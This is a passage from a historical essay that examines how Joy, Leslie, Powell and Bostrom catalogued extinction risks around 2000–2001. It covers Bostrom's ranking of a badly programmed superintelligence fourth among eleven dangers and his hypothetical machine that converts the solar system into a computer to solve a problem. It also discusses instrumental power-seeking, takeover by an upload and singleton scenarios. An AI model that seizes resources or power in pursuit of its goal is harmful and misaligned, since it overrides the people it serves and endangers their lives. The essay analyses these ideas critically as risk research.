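Joy's struggles to make software reliable also suggested to him that people overestimate their ability to design things. In a letter to *Wired*, Jennifer Pournelle of the University of California countered that if programmers could not write a word processor without bugs, they were a very long way from the technologies he feared. Both inferences are reasonable, because bad engineering makes powerful machines less likely to arrive soon and more likely to go wrong when they do.

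Joy proposed "relinquishment", giving up research too dangerous to pursue. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international convention of 1972. Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000), a selection of letters about the essay, includes Kurzweil's answer that a ban on whole fields would drive them underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. Kurzweil preferred to give up narrower lines of work. Vinge liked that distinction and added that a ban was probably bad if enforcing it required technology that nobody had given up.

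### Leslie's 30 per cent without the five centuries

To show how serious the danger was, Joy cited Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction was "at least 30 percent". He also cited Kurzweil's belief that humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through".

The figure is correct, but Joy left out the period it covers. As the quotation in Times Higher Education makes clear, Leslie meant the next five centuries. In an essay about machines that might arrive by 2030, readers would naturally have assumed something much shorter. If the danger is the same every year, a 30 per cent risk over 500 years gives a risk over one century of

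$$1-0.7^{100/500}\approx 0.07,$$

or about 7 per cent. Leslie's total also included nuclear war, pollution, asteroids and everything else on his list, so it says little about Joy's three technologies.

Joy added in a note that the probability would be substantially higher for anyone who accepted the doomsday argument. But Leslie said privately that the 30 per cent figure already took the argument into account. Joy seems to have mistaken the revised risk for the starting one, which would mean applying the argument twice.

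### A reply from Xerox

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Joy within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) compared Joy's essay with 1950s predictions that every house would have its own nuclear power plant. Those forecasts had considered only the technology. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties then slowed nuclear power "to a crawl".

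Brown and Duguid thought that the same was already happening to genetic engineering, where consumers were boycotting modified foods and Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds. They thought nanotechnology was still almost entirely at the design stage. They considered worries about robots premature, because robots could not learn "in any significant way" and so would lack common sense for a long time. They also accused futurologists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as though every step after the first were easy, a criticism that fits Joy's leap from one robot to a robot species well.

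Their point about learning was reasonable for the machines of 2000, but learning has since become the basis of the most capable ones. Their argument about society doesn't depend on that point, but nuclear power is a weak example for it. Joy drew on the nuclear arms race instead. Public opposition did far less to stop nuclear weapons than nuclear power, and by *Discover*'s count the United States and Russia still had almost 19,000 active warheads between them. Customers and neighbours have much less power over a weapon that a government thinks its rivals are building than over a product that needs their consent.

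### What editors printed and what specialists believed

Magazine articles are good evidence of what editors thought their readers would accept. Smith reports that Katrina Heron, the editor of *Wired*, chose Joy to write the essay because people considered him sane and socially conscious. Brown and Duguid were surprised to find the essay in a magazine that had enthusiastically promoted the digital age for most of a decade. Joy's standing probably helped make the subject respectable. Powell seems to have judged his readers in a similar way. His yawn suggests he assumed they knew the robot revolt as entertainment, and he named two well-known scientists before asking readers to consider anything like it.

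Both articles are poor guides to specialist opinion. Powell's two experts had looked forward to mechanical successors for years, and Joy chose his quotations because they disturbed him. The editors of *Wired* selected which letters to print, so the letters aren't a survey either, but they show that people who took Joy seriously could still rank the dangers differently. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the real threat to human existence came from biotechnology. Rich Gold, a manager at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, found robots "less worrisome" and wanted to treat genetic engineering about as cautiously as plutonium. Richard Wallace, who wrote a chat program called Alice, complained that most people in robotics and AI were "barely scratching out a living".

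Leslie also ranked machines lower than Joy did, telling Smith that global warming and biological warfare were more immediate concerns than superintelligent computers or grey goo. He thought machines were more likely to take over with our "tacit or explicit blessing" than against our wishes. He would not mind a takeover if the machines were conscious, but he still doubted that they would be. Moravec told Smith that Joy had accepted the possibility of intelligent machines and then "panicked". Justin Rattner, who ran Intel's microprocessor research, suggested that Joy had seen *The Matrix* too many times.

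Specialists disagreed sharply at the October conference, held at Carnegie Mellon, Moravec's university. Scientific American described the panel as "mostly true believers", who expected computers to equal or surpass human reasoning within fifty years and mainly debated whether the machines would obey us or destroy us. But Raj Reddy, who had founded the university's Robotics Institute, said that none of the predictions of Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true. He did not think society would be willing to spend billions of dollars on robots that exceed human capabilities.

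## Machine intelligence in Nick Bostrom's ranking of 2001

Six months after the Carnegie Mellon conference, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Yale University, presented a catalogue of extinction risks in Palo Alto, California. Unlike Leslie and Powell, who had listed dangers without ranking them, Bostrom ordered his by probability. He put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven ways intelligent life might suddenly end. He also described disasters in which machine minds take over the future without necessarily killing everyone.

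### From a talk to a journal article

Bostrom spoke at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler chaired. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015), a notice of the talk, dates the event to 20–22 April 2001 and gives the subtitle "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong". According to the Foresight Institute's programme (2001), Drexler opened both main days with a talk on nanotechnology. The Singularity Institute, a small organisation whose staff hoped to build a safe superintelligent machine, also had a session, so the audience probably needed little persuading that such machines were possible.

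On 12 May 2001, Bostrom announced a "presentable version" of the paper in a mailing-list message headed *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2001). The finished article, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), appeared the following March in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. The journal had published Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power under its earlier name, the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Transhumanists hope to use technology to extend human abilities.

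The catalogue dates from 2001 and is the last of the period, although its wording was finalised slightly later. Bostrom rewrote the abstract between May and publication, and added a note on American defence priorities after the attacks of 11 September. He may also have adjusted the ranking.

### Risks to intelligent life and its potential

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. His examples included a stolen car, which is a personal and endurable loss, genocide, which is local but terminal for its victims, and the thinning of the ozone layer, which is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that its outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

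This definition covers all intelligent life that began on Earth, human or not. If conscious machines with good lives peacefully replaced people, that need not be an existential disaster, because intelligent life would continue and might achieve more than people could. A disaster that killed nobody could still qualify if it permanently prevented intelligent life from reaching most of its potential.

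Bostrom also counted a danger as a risk if people had some reason to think it possible and could not rule it out. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still called the test an existential risk, given what people knew at the time. By that standard, he could include a machine that nobody knew how to build in the same list as existing weapons.

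Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes whose names partly echo T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper instead of a bang.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Someone releases microscopic machines that destroy the living world |
| Crunch | Humans survive but never reach posthumanity | Civilisation collapses and cannot recover because the easily mined coal and oil have gone |
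| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in a very narrow and undesirable form | One upload takes control and shapes the future to suit itself |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses almost everything we value | Competition eliminates every activity that is not productive |

Bostrom used "posthumanity" to mean a society of beings whom technology has given much greater abilities and much longer lives than ours. Three of the four classes refer to it, so the scheme depends on the view that becoming posthuman is a large part of humanity's potential. Someone content with another million years of ordinary human life would not regard every crunch as a disaster.

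### Eleven bangs in order

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause the extinction of intelligent life. He offered the order as a basis for discussion and gave no separate probabilities.

| Rank | Danger | How it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | A terrorist or a hostile state releases self-replicating machines |
| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | All-out war, perhaps followed by a nuclear winter |
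| 3 | Shutdown of a simulation | We live in a computer simulation and somebody turns it off |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | A machine destroys humanity in pursuit of a mistaken goal |
| 5 | Genetically engineered biological agent | Someone designs a virus that spreads for a long time before it kills |
| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology | Grey goo escapes |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | A danger that nobody has imagined |
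| 8 | Physics disasters | An accelerator experiment causes a vacuum disaster or makes a small black hole |
| 9 | Naturally occurring disease | A disease as deadly as AIDS spreads as easily as a cold |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | A body more than a kilometre across hits the Earth |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | Warming reinforces itself, as it may have done on Venus |

Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first because Bostrom thought a destructive replicator would be much easier to build than a defence against it. Such machines would also need no rare materials or large factories, so governments would find them hard to control.

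The third-ranked risk, that we live in a simulation whose operators could end it at any time, also depends on forecasts about computers. Bostrom argued that future civilisations might have enough computing power to simulate their ancestors in detail, and he cited Moravec's two books for the scale of that power. If a civilisation ran a thousand such simulations, each with as many people as the original history, only one in 1,001 of the people who seemed to be living around 2000 would be living in the original. If we could not tell which group we belonged to, we should then think it very likely that we are simulated. The argument works only if simulated people are conscious, and Leslie doubted that computers could be.

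### The machine asked to solve a mathematical problem

To illustrate his fourth danger, Bostrom imagined a person asking a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

Bostrom described the mistake as promoting a subgoal to a supergoal. A supergoal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while a subgoal is a means to something else. A mathematician usually wants to solve a problem in order to understand something, put the solution to use or win a prize, all of which require people to be alive. If programmers make the solution the machine's supergoal, they leave out these purposes and the requirement that people survive.

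Suppose that the computers already on Earth give the machine a 90 per cent chance of finding the answer, and that a computer made from the whole solar system would raise this to 99.9 per cent. Building the larger computer would kill everyone, so a person would not do it for an extra 9.9 percentage points. A machine that values only the answer would build it, because the chance of success is higher and the machine has no reason to spare human lives.

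Bostrom referred readers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, for the analysis behind this example. He cited version 0.9 of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, whose first full version came out on 15 June 2001. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", named after a famous problem about prime numbers that was then unsolved. A machine asked to solve the problem converts the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing. LessWrong's short encyclopaedia entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* suggests that the idea may have originated with Marvin Minsky, in slightly different words.

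Yudkowsky also explained why a machine might seek power without being told to. Some subgoals are useful for many supergoals, and becoming more capable is the most obvious. A machine whose goal is to prove a theorem and one whose goal is to cure a disease would both benefit from more computing power.

Yet Yudkowsky considered the catastrophe avoidable, and distinguished two ways it could happen. In one, the machine cares about people but does not think far enough ahead to see that dismantling the planets would harm them. As a simple safeguard, he proposed that the machine check how many grams of matter an action would affect, and think much harder about the consequences when the number is large. He added that a machine clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice the harm, and that researchers would first see many smaller mistakes of this kind in the laboratory.

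In the other, the programmers make the mathematical problem the machine's supergoal, perhaps its only one. This is the error in Bostrom's example. Yudkowsky wrote that it would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", but he admitted that subtler versions were among the more common proposals from people who worried about controlling AI. They wanted to give a machine fixed orders because they thought any discretion would be a loophole.

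Yudkowsky's reassurances apply much better to the machine that cares about people, because greater intelligence would help it foresee harm and it would then hold back. A machine whose only goal is to find a proof might foresee the harm and carry on. Laboratory tests might not expose this danger, because the best way for the machine to pursue its goal with only an ordinary computer would be to do mathematics.

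### A mistaken goal instead of malice

Earlier cataloguers gave other reasons why machines might end the human race, or gave none. Bostrom's mathematical machine would do it by doing exactly what its programmers built it to do, without malice, malfunction or anyone's agreement that it should replace humanity. Engineers can replace a faulty chip that reports nonexistent missiles, or add a second chip to check it, but better hardware would only make Bostrom's machine pursue the wrong goal more dependably. People have to prevent the problem earlier, when they decide what goal to give the machine.

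This mechanism was new to extinction catalogues, though Yudkowsky had already worked it out in much more detail. Bostrom stated that the machine's "enormous intellectual advantage" would have to give it the power to destroy humanity, but in the entry he assumed this without argument. A critic could therefore accept his account of goals and still doubt that a machine running on a laboratory computer could gain control of the planets.

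In a note, Bostrom distinguished his fear from the idea, which he called common in the mass media, that robots of roughly human ability would exterminate people in a conventional war. He considered such a war extremely improbable, and cited *March of the Machines* (1997), by the British roboticist Kevin Warwick, as a defence of the idea.

Bostrom gave no reason in the note, but a later passage of the article is relevant. He suspected that people judge how likely a future is partly by whether it resembles stories they know. Films favour struggles that human heroes can win, and sudden extinction would be dull to watch, so viewers may overestimate the chance of fighting robot warriors and underestimate the chance of sudden extinction. He called this the good-story bias. It is a reason to distrust the feeling that a robot war is likely, but it does not show that one is unlikely. A better reason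 to think a robot war unlikely is that robots no cleverer than people would have no obvious advantage at the start, and people would already control the factories and power stations the robots needed.

Like Powell, Bostrom dismissed the robot revolt of fiction, but he still ranked machines near the top, in fourth place, because the danger he described did not depend on a revolt.

### Machine minds among the shrieks and whimpers

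The fourth bang is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's own definitions. He defines a bang as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, but a superintelligence that killed everyone would itself be intelligent and would have originated on Earth. Unless it then destroyed itself, intelligent life would survive. The event therefore seems to belong among disasters that ruin the potential of intelligent life without ending it.

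Bostrom listed "flawed superintelligence" a second time, as a shriek, in which the machine takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given. In another note he considered a flawed superintelligence that holds humanity back forever. This outcome would be a shriek if the machine counted as a form of posthumanity, and otherwise probably a crunch. (The note says "whimper", but he attached it to the crunches.) The same programming error could therefore fall into three classes, depending on who survives and whether the machine counts as a form of posthumanity. Bostrom later proposed an improved classification in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013).

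Machine minds are more prominent among the shrieks than among the bangs. Bostrom listed a takeover by an upload first among the shrieks, apparently because he thought it the most likely. In this scenario, people learn to copy a brain into a computer before they can build an artificial mind of human ability. Somebody then makes an upload more capable by running it faster, giving it more hardware or improving its design. If this sets off an intelligence explosion of the kind I. J. Good had described, one upload could become superhuman while everyone else stays much the same. It could invent new technologies, prevent anyone else from uploading and arrange the world to suit its own preferences.

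The upload's motives come from the person it once was, so this risk does not depend on a programmer choosing the wrong goal. Moravec and Minsky had recommended uploading as a way for people to share in the machines' future. Bostrom agreed that a successful upload would keep the person's memories, values and consciousness, but pointed out that it might also keep the person's selfishness.

Another shriek is a repressive world government. A small group that controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals could permanently impose its own values on everyone. Careful programming would not prevent this, because the machine would be working as its owners intended. Drexler had feared that advanced machines would free a government from needing its people. Bostrom's scenario would count as an existential disaster even if everyone survived.

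The main scenario that Bostrom called a "whimper" is slower and could happen without anyone intending it. Human evolution is slow because a generation takes at least about fifteen years, whereas uploads and artificial minds could copy themselves almost instantly and redesign themselves in anticipation of competition. In a competitive economy, those that spend some of their resources on unproductive things they enjoy, which Bostrom called "hobbyists", would fall behind those that reinvest everything.

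Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and the hobbyists' wealth grows by 5 per cent a year while the others' grows by 10. After a century, the hobbyists own about 1 per cent of the total, though they are about 130 times richer than when they began. They could live comfortably on that if property rights were secure, but otherwise their stronger rivals could take what they had, and they would die out. Play, art and friendship might disappear with them. Bostrom added that the activities that outcompeted these might not involve consciousness at all, so the result could be the lifeless prosperity that Leslie feared, even if nobody had decided to hand over the world.

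Taxing the non-hobbyists would help only if no society could gain an advantage by refusing to do so. Bostrom therefore thought the only remedy might be what he called a singleton, a world with a single independent agent at the highest level. That agent could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. But a world under the repressive government he listed among his shrieks would also be a singleton. Any power strong enough to prevent the whimper would be strong enough to cause the shriek, so the outcome would depend largely on who held that power and what they wanted.

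### At least 25 per cent

Bostrom's subjective opinion was that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He explained that one way to estimate the chance of success is to add up the probabilities of the separate disasters and subtract the sum from one. This works if each probability is the chance that a particular disaster will be the first to ruin our future, since only one can be first. He did not publish the separate figures, so readers cannot check the sum.

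He also considered more general evidence. He thought the absence of any sign of alien civilisations revealed little, because it might mean that advanced societies usually destroy themselves, but might equally mean that life rarely evolves that far. His simulation argument was more worrying. He reasoned that if we are not in a simulation, then either we will almost certainly never reach the posthuman stage, or hardly any posthuman civilisation contains individuals who run many simulations of their ancestors.

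The ranking limits the fourth bang's share of the risk but sets no minimum. If all the bangs together carried a 25 per cent risk, the fourth could carry at most 6.25 per cent, because three others were at least as likely. The ranking also leaves out the shrieks, which Bostrom thought had "substantial probability". The total risk he assigned to machine minds could therefore have been anything from a small part of the 25 per cent to most of it.

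Leslie's 30 per cent, for human extinction over five centuries, looks similar but includes an increase for the doomsday argument, which Bostrom did not apply. Bostrom's figure also covers existential disasters that people survive. In the article he gave it no time limit. When Bostrom repeated the figure in 2009, he described it as the risk "in this century". On that reading he was far more pessimistic than Leslie, since a 25 per cent risk in every century would add up to

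$$1-0.75^{5}\approx 0.76$$

over five centuries, or 76 per cent.

### Why he wanted superintelligence early

Bostrom ranked superintelligence among the gravest dangers but recommended developing it early. He thought that stopping a technology with large commercial value was probably impossible, but that people could influence the order in which technologies arrived. He argued for delaying the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against other dangers, a policy he called differential technological development.

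Bostrom thought superintelligence was one of the technologies especially worth promoting. It could advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the period in which dangerous replicators existed without adequate defences. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception was that it would make uploading much easier, which would matter if uploads were a safer route to superintelligence than artificial minds.

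The advice conflicts with the ranking only if people can avoid superintelligence altogether. Bostrom's answer was that they will have to face its dangers "at some point no matter what". If so, meeting them early adds no new danger, and surviving them makes the others smaller. Suppose that nanotechnology carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster if it comes first, but only 5 per cent if a superintelligence is there to help, and that superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk either way. The chances of surviving both are

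$$\text{nanotechnology first: } 0.80\times 0.90=0.72$$

$$\text{superintelligence first: } 0.90\times 0.95\approx 0.86.$$

But the risk from superintelligence may be higher if it is developed in a hurry, because people would have less time to work out what goals to give the machine. Bostrom's fourth danger is a mistake about those goals. In this example, the advantage disappears if haste raises the risk from 10 per cent to about 24 per cent. Bostrom made a reasonable case for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, but a weaker one for developing it soon. Delaying nanotechnology would also put superintelligence first, and leave more time to work on the machine's goals.

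Elsewhere in the article, Bostrom gave reasons against delay. Since he counted a permanent failure to reach posthumanity as an existential disaster, giving up advanced technology could not be safe by his definition. He also noted that 150,000 people were dying every day. If a desirable future had to include most people then alive, even a smooth transition eighty years later would be a disaster for nearly all of them. He left open whether to accept that view.

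Bostrom proposed stronger measures for nanotechnology than for superintelligence. If a country insisted on developing nanotechnology without adequate regulation, and persuasion failed, he thought other states might have to use force. He proposed no inspections or limits for superintelligence. His recommendations on specific risks included telescopes to find asteroids and a watchdog for physics experiments, but no programme of work on machine goals.

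Yudkowsky made the same argument about order on 30 April 2001 in a mailing-list message headed *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, writing that success with friendly AI would improve the prospects for nanotechnology more than the reverse (Yudkowsky 2001). He also asked whether Bostrom's paper was out yet, so he probably had not taken the point from the finished text. The two men may have discussed it or reached it separately.

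The message was also a reply to Joy's proposal to give up dangerous research. Yudkowsky compared a fixed 20 per cent risk with a gamble that had a 1 per cent chance of removing all risk and a 99 per cent chance of raising it to 60 per cent, for example because rogue groups built the technology in secret. The gamble's overall risk is 59.4 per cent, almost three times the fixed risk. Yudkowsky thought Joy preferred the gamble because Joy could not tolerate any existential risk. The result depends on the numbers Yudkowsky chose, and the same calculation would favour Joy's proposal if relinquishment had more than a two-in-three chance of success.

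### The sources in his notes

In his notes, Bostrom pointed to the first two chapters of Leslie's "excellent book" and to Powell's shorter treatment in *Discover* for the list of bangs. He mentioned the controversy over Joy's essay, which had drawn attention to some of the dangers. He thanked Leslie for comments and Joy for discussion.

On superintelligence, Bostrom cited three works by Moravec, Vinge's essay, Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, his own 1998 article and a critical discussion of Vinge led by Hanson. Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil had mainly argued that such machines were coming. Yudkowsky was the only source he cited on how a superintelligence might go wrong because of its goals. He did not cite Asimov, and he cited Drexler's *Engines of Creation* only on nanotechnology, although it also has a passage on thinking machines.

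In February 2002, members of a mailing list were discussing the most likely ways for the world to end. One of them wanted to add nanotechnology and runaway AI to a list of ecological and biological disasters, but did not know how to rank them. In a reply headed *Re: Top 10 ways the world will end*, Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute recommended Bostrom's paper as one of the "more definitive works" on the subject (Atkins 2002). Atkins had commented on a draft of the paper.

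## How much attention machines received beside nuclear war, pollution and physics disasters

Leslie, Powell and Bostrom all included machines in their catalogues, but inclusion alone can be weak evidence of how seriously they took them. Other evidence includes where they placed machines, how many words they devoted to them, what odds they gave and what readers noticed. These measures conflict. Two of the three texts devote more words to machines than to nuclear war, yet reviewers of Leslie's book hardly mentioned machines.

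### Where machines came in the lists

The list that Bracewell copied from Leslie's book for Times Higher Education has 23 dangers, not counting the risks from philosophy. Nuclear war is first, computers are eighteenth, and the two physics disasters are twentieth and twenty-first. Leslie covered the familiar dangers in one chapter, "War, Pollution, Disease", and the rest in a second, "Other Dangers".

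The essay Leslie published a month before the book lists the risks in a different order. It begins with nuclear war, moves through pollution and disease to the physics disasters, and ends with computers. He is unlikely to have changed his mind about the dangers in a month, so the order probably reflects how he organized each piece rather than how serious he thought each risk was.

Powell listed robots sixteenth out of twenty, straight after global war. He began with threats from space, so asteroids come first and stray black holes fourth. He can't have meant the order as a ranking by danger, because he placed black holes above nuclear war but wrote that one was "not terribly likely" to be heading our way.

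Only Bostrom meant his order as a ranking. He put nuclear war second, machines fourth, physics disasters eighth and runaway global warming eleventh and last. Pollution is not among his bangs. He listed the build-up of air pollution, along with supervolcanoes and the loss of biodiversity, among the hazards that seemed too unlikely to cause one. Leslie had counted poisoning by pollution among the risks already recognised. In 2002 he still discussed pollution as a possible cause of extinction and left computers out. Machines' higher place in 2001 may therefore reflect only a difference between two philosophers.

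Bostrom's ranking is hard to reconcile with another remark in the same article. He wrote that nuclear war and asteroid strikes were "mere preludes" to the existential risks of the twenty-first century, but he ranked nuclear war above every bang except the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology. In that remark, he may have been thinking of all the new technologies together, including the disasters that leave survivors.

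### Counting the words

The table compares how many words Leslie's essay, Powell's list and the section on bangs in Bostrom's article devote to six kinds of danger. The figures are hand counts of the main text, excluding headings, footnotes and reference numbers. A hyphenated compound counts as one word. Leslie's essay has no headings, so each sentence or clause counts towards the danger it describes.

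| Danger | Essay, 1996 | *Discover* list, 2000 | Bangs, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 110 | 242 | 89 |
| Nuclear war | 43 | 173 | 152 |
| Pollution | 93 | 181 | no entry |
| Global warming | 100 | 191 | 64 |
| Nanotechnology | 57 | 181 | 597 |
| Physics experiments | 240 | 221 | 276 |

Leslie gave computers about two and a half times as many words as nuclear war. Of the roughly 910 words he wrote on particular dangers, 12 per cent were on computers and 26 per cent on physics experiments. An even split among his eleven topics would have given each about 9 per cent. The comparison depends partly on how one groups the topics, because pollution, global warming and his paragraph on environmental collapse together take up 262 words, slightly more than physics experiments.

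His passage on computers also covers several dangers. Eleven of its 110 words are about the control of nuclear weapons and could equally count towards nuclear war. Another 71 are about computers overtaking and replacing humans. If only those 71 words are counted, this danger still got more space than nuclear war, but less than pollution.

The robots entry in *Discover* is the longest of the six in the table, but 79 of its words are about virtual reality. Without them it has 163, ten fewer than the entry on global war. Powell gave only 36 words, including "Yawn", to the robot revolt in the entry's title. Only 72 of the 173 words on global war are about nuclear weapons and missile defence, and the rest are mostly about biological weapons. Machines therefore got more words than nuclear war only if one counts the merging of people with machines as well as the revolt.

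Bostrom, unusually, also ranked the dangers, and the lengths of his entries are a poor guide to how much each one concerned him. His entry on badly programmed superintelligence is the third shortest of the eleven, although he ranked the danger fourth. Physics disasters, which he ranked eighth, got three times as many words. Accidental grey goo, ranked sixth, got 260 words, far more than nuclear war, ranked second.

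The count for the bangs also understates his interest in machines, because he gave them about 340 more words among the shrieks. That raises the total to about 430 words, still far fewer than he gave nanotechnology.

Bostrom's page references to Leslie's book give a rough idea of how much space it gave each danger. He cited page 26 for the world's stock of plutonium and page 81 for past mass extinctions. If those pages come from Leslie's discussions of nuclear war and asteroids, the seven familiar dangers took up some 55 pages, or about eight each. The next chapter covered computers and fifteen other dangers.

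### Why physics took so many words

Physics disasters needed more explanation than nuclear war because few readers had heard of them. An argument about whether such disasters could happen at all also took up much of the space.

Leslie described two physics disasters. In the first, an accelerator produces a small lump of quark matter, which turns everything it touches into more quark matter until it has consumed the Earth. In the second, the vacuum disaster, empty space changes state, and the change spreads outwards at nearly the speed of light. He compared empty space to a ball resting in a hollow on a hillside, which a violent enough shove would send down into the valley.

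The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Earth throughout its history, so if such collisions could start a quark-matter disaster, one should have happened already. Leslie thought this argument might fail because cosmic rays would create only minute lumps of quark matter high in the atmosphere, and these might decay before they touched enough ordinary matter to grow. He accepted that even the most violent collisions between cosmic rays had not been energetic enough to start a vacuum disaster, but thought future accelerators might reach higher energies.

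Before the *Discover* list appeared, London's Sunday Times had reported that a new collider on Long Island, New York, might create a tiny black hole that would slowly consume the planet. The laboratory's director asked a panel to investigate, and it dismissed the idea. Powell pointed out that the physicists had shown only that this collider was too weak, and added that people could always build a bigger one.

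Bostrom conceded that physics disasters seemed impossible according to the best theories of the time. He worried more that an experiment might cause a disaster nobody had thought of, since physicists often discover strange new phenomena.

In all three texts, about half the words on physics disasters discuss whether they could happen: 118 of 240 in Leslie's essay, 117 of 221 in *Discover* and 154 of 276 in Bostrom's article. The entries on machines contain very little such discussion. Powell remarked that there were still no smart robots. Bostrom assumed that a superintelligence would be powerful enough to destroy humanity. Leslie's doubt about machine consciousness did not bear on whether machines would replace humans.

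The authors could have discussed objections, since Penrose had published his case against thinking machines years earlier. But no one knew how to build such a machine, so no one could make a calculation like a physicist's comparison of a particular collider's energy with that of cosmic rays. The short entries on machines may therefore reflect how little material the authors had, as well as how concerned they were.

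### Why nuclear war took so few

Nuclear war could be covered briefly because it had already received so much attention, which Beard and Torres describe. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Two years later the *Bulletin* introduced its Doomsday Clock, which shows how close its editors think the world is to destruction. In 1957 scientists began the Pugwash conferences on reducing the nuclear danger. During the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues warned that smoke from burning cities could block the sunlight and cause a nuclear winter, and perhaps human extinction.

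Pollution had a large literature. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* made the public aware of the dangers of pesticides, and in 1972 *The Limits to Growth* used a computer model to study population, pollution and resources together. An author who mentioned either subject in the 1990s could expect readers to know much of the background.

Brief coverage of nuclear war does not show that a writer thought it unimportant. In his recommendations, Bostrom wrote that there was already a "vast literature" on reducing the danger and that he had nothing to add to it. Leslie wrote only 43 words about nuclear war in his essay, but he began his explanation of the 5 per cent risk with it.

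Timing may also have affected how much space nuclear war received, and a catalogue from the early 1980s would probably have given it more. In 1991, after the Cold War ended, the *Bulletin* set its clock at 17 minutes to midnight, the furthest it has ever been. Powell wrote in 2000 that nuclear war "seems unlikely today", though he warned that political situations change.

By 2001, scientists and journalists had written far less about machines as a threat to humanity than about nuclear war or pollution. For their material on machines, all three authors relied on a handful of forecasters. The word counts do not measure this wider difference, because they compare the dangers only within three short texts.

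### No separate odds for machines

None of the three authors gave a separate probability that machines would end the human race. Leslie and Bostrom each gave only a total for all risks combined, and Powell gave no total.

They had better numbers for some other dangers. Bostrom reported that an object at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years. The chance of such an impact in any one century is therefore about

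$$\frac{100}{500{,}000}=0.0002,$$

or 0.02 per cent. The chance of extinction is lower still, because he thought the object would probably have to be between three and ten kilometres across. Here a low rank does go with a low number, since he put asteroids and comets tenth.

Bostrom quoted people in authority on the likelihood of nuclear war. President Kennedy is supposed to have put the chance of war between the United States and the Soviet Union at between one in three and even, though this was not an estimate of the chance of extinction. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to design early American nuclear strategy, was reportedly certain that a nuclear war would happen and kill everyone. Neither Bostrom nor the other two quoted anyone who had given odds of any kind for a disaster caused by machines.

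Powell described in words how likely some of the dangers were. He quoted an astrophysicist who thought the collapse of the vacuum "not very likely", and reported that the collider panel had found collider disasters "pretty much impossible". For machines, he repeated Moravec's date of 2040, which is not an estimate of how likely they are to end the human race.

Readers also cannot infer the size of a risk from its place in a ranking. Suppose one person gives the first four dangers on Bostrom's list probabilities of 8, 6, 5 and 5 per cent, and another gives them 20, 3, 1 and 0.1 per cent. The totals are almost the same, and superintelligence, the fourth danger, ranks joint third for the first person and fourth for the second. But the first person thinks superintelligence is fifty times as likely to end the human race.

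### What Leslie's reviewers noticed

Most reviewers of Leslie's book were more interested in the doomsday argument than in particular dangers. Greenberg wrote in the London Review of Books that the book's most interesting questions were about how probability can mislead us, despite its subtitle about the science and ethics of human extinction. In *Doom soon?*, Tännsjö (1997) broadly sympathised with the book, but he found the doomsday argument unconvincing and thought Leslie had neglected the "repugnant conclusion". This is a problem for anyone who wants to maximise total happiness, because an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members are all very happy.

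Bracewell was an engineer and well placed to comment on computers, but his review in Times Higher Education mentions them only in the list he copied from Leslie's book. He discussed pollution instead, asking whether people in thinly populated regions would survive it, and reported Leslie's answer that some of its effects are global and might kill everyone. Bracewell was most worried about population growth, and ended by saying that the risk to concentrate on was whether humanity could control it.

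Allemang's *Quill and Quire* review of Leslie mentions nuclear war, overpopulation, comets, exploding black holes, supernovas, nanotechnology and the vacuum disaster. He came closest to discussing computers when he praised the material on false alarms in military detection systems, but he treated it as information about war. He thought burning rainforests were much easier for readers to understand than an unstable vacuum.

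In his review in *The Long View*, John Reilly passed quickly over asteroids, the greenhouse effect and a universal plague. He found the vacuum disaster the most intriguing of the technological dangers, although he was fairly sure it was imaginary. He added that some people feared such a disaster enough to picket Fermilab, a physics laboratory in Illinois, and demand that it close an accelerator.

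Quentin Smith gives computers slightly more attention in his 1998 critical notice. Its 24 notes include three on the Chernobyl accident, two on nuclear winter and one on accidental nuclear war. One other note is about computers, and only because Leslie had sent Smith the forecasts about the millennium bug.

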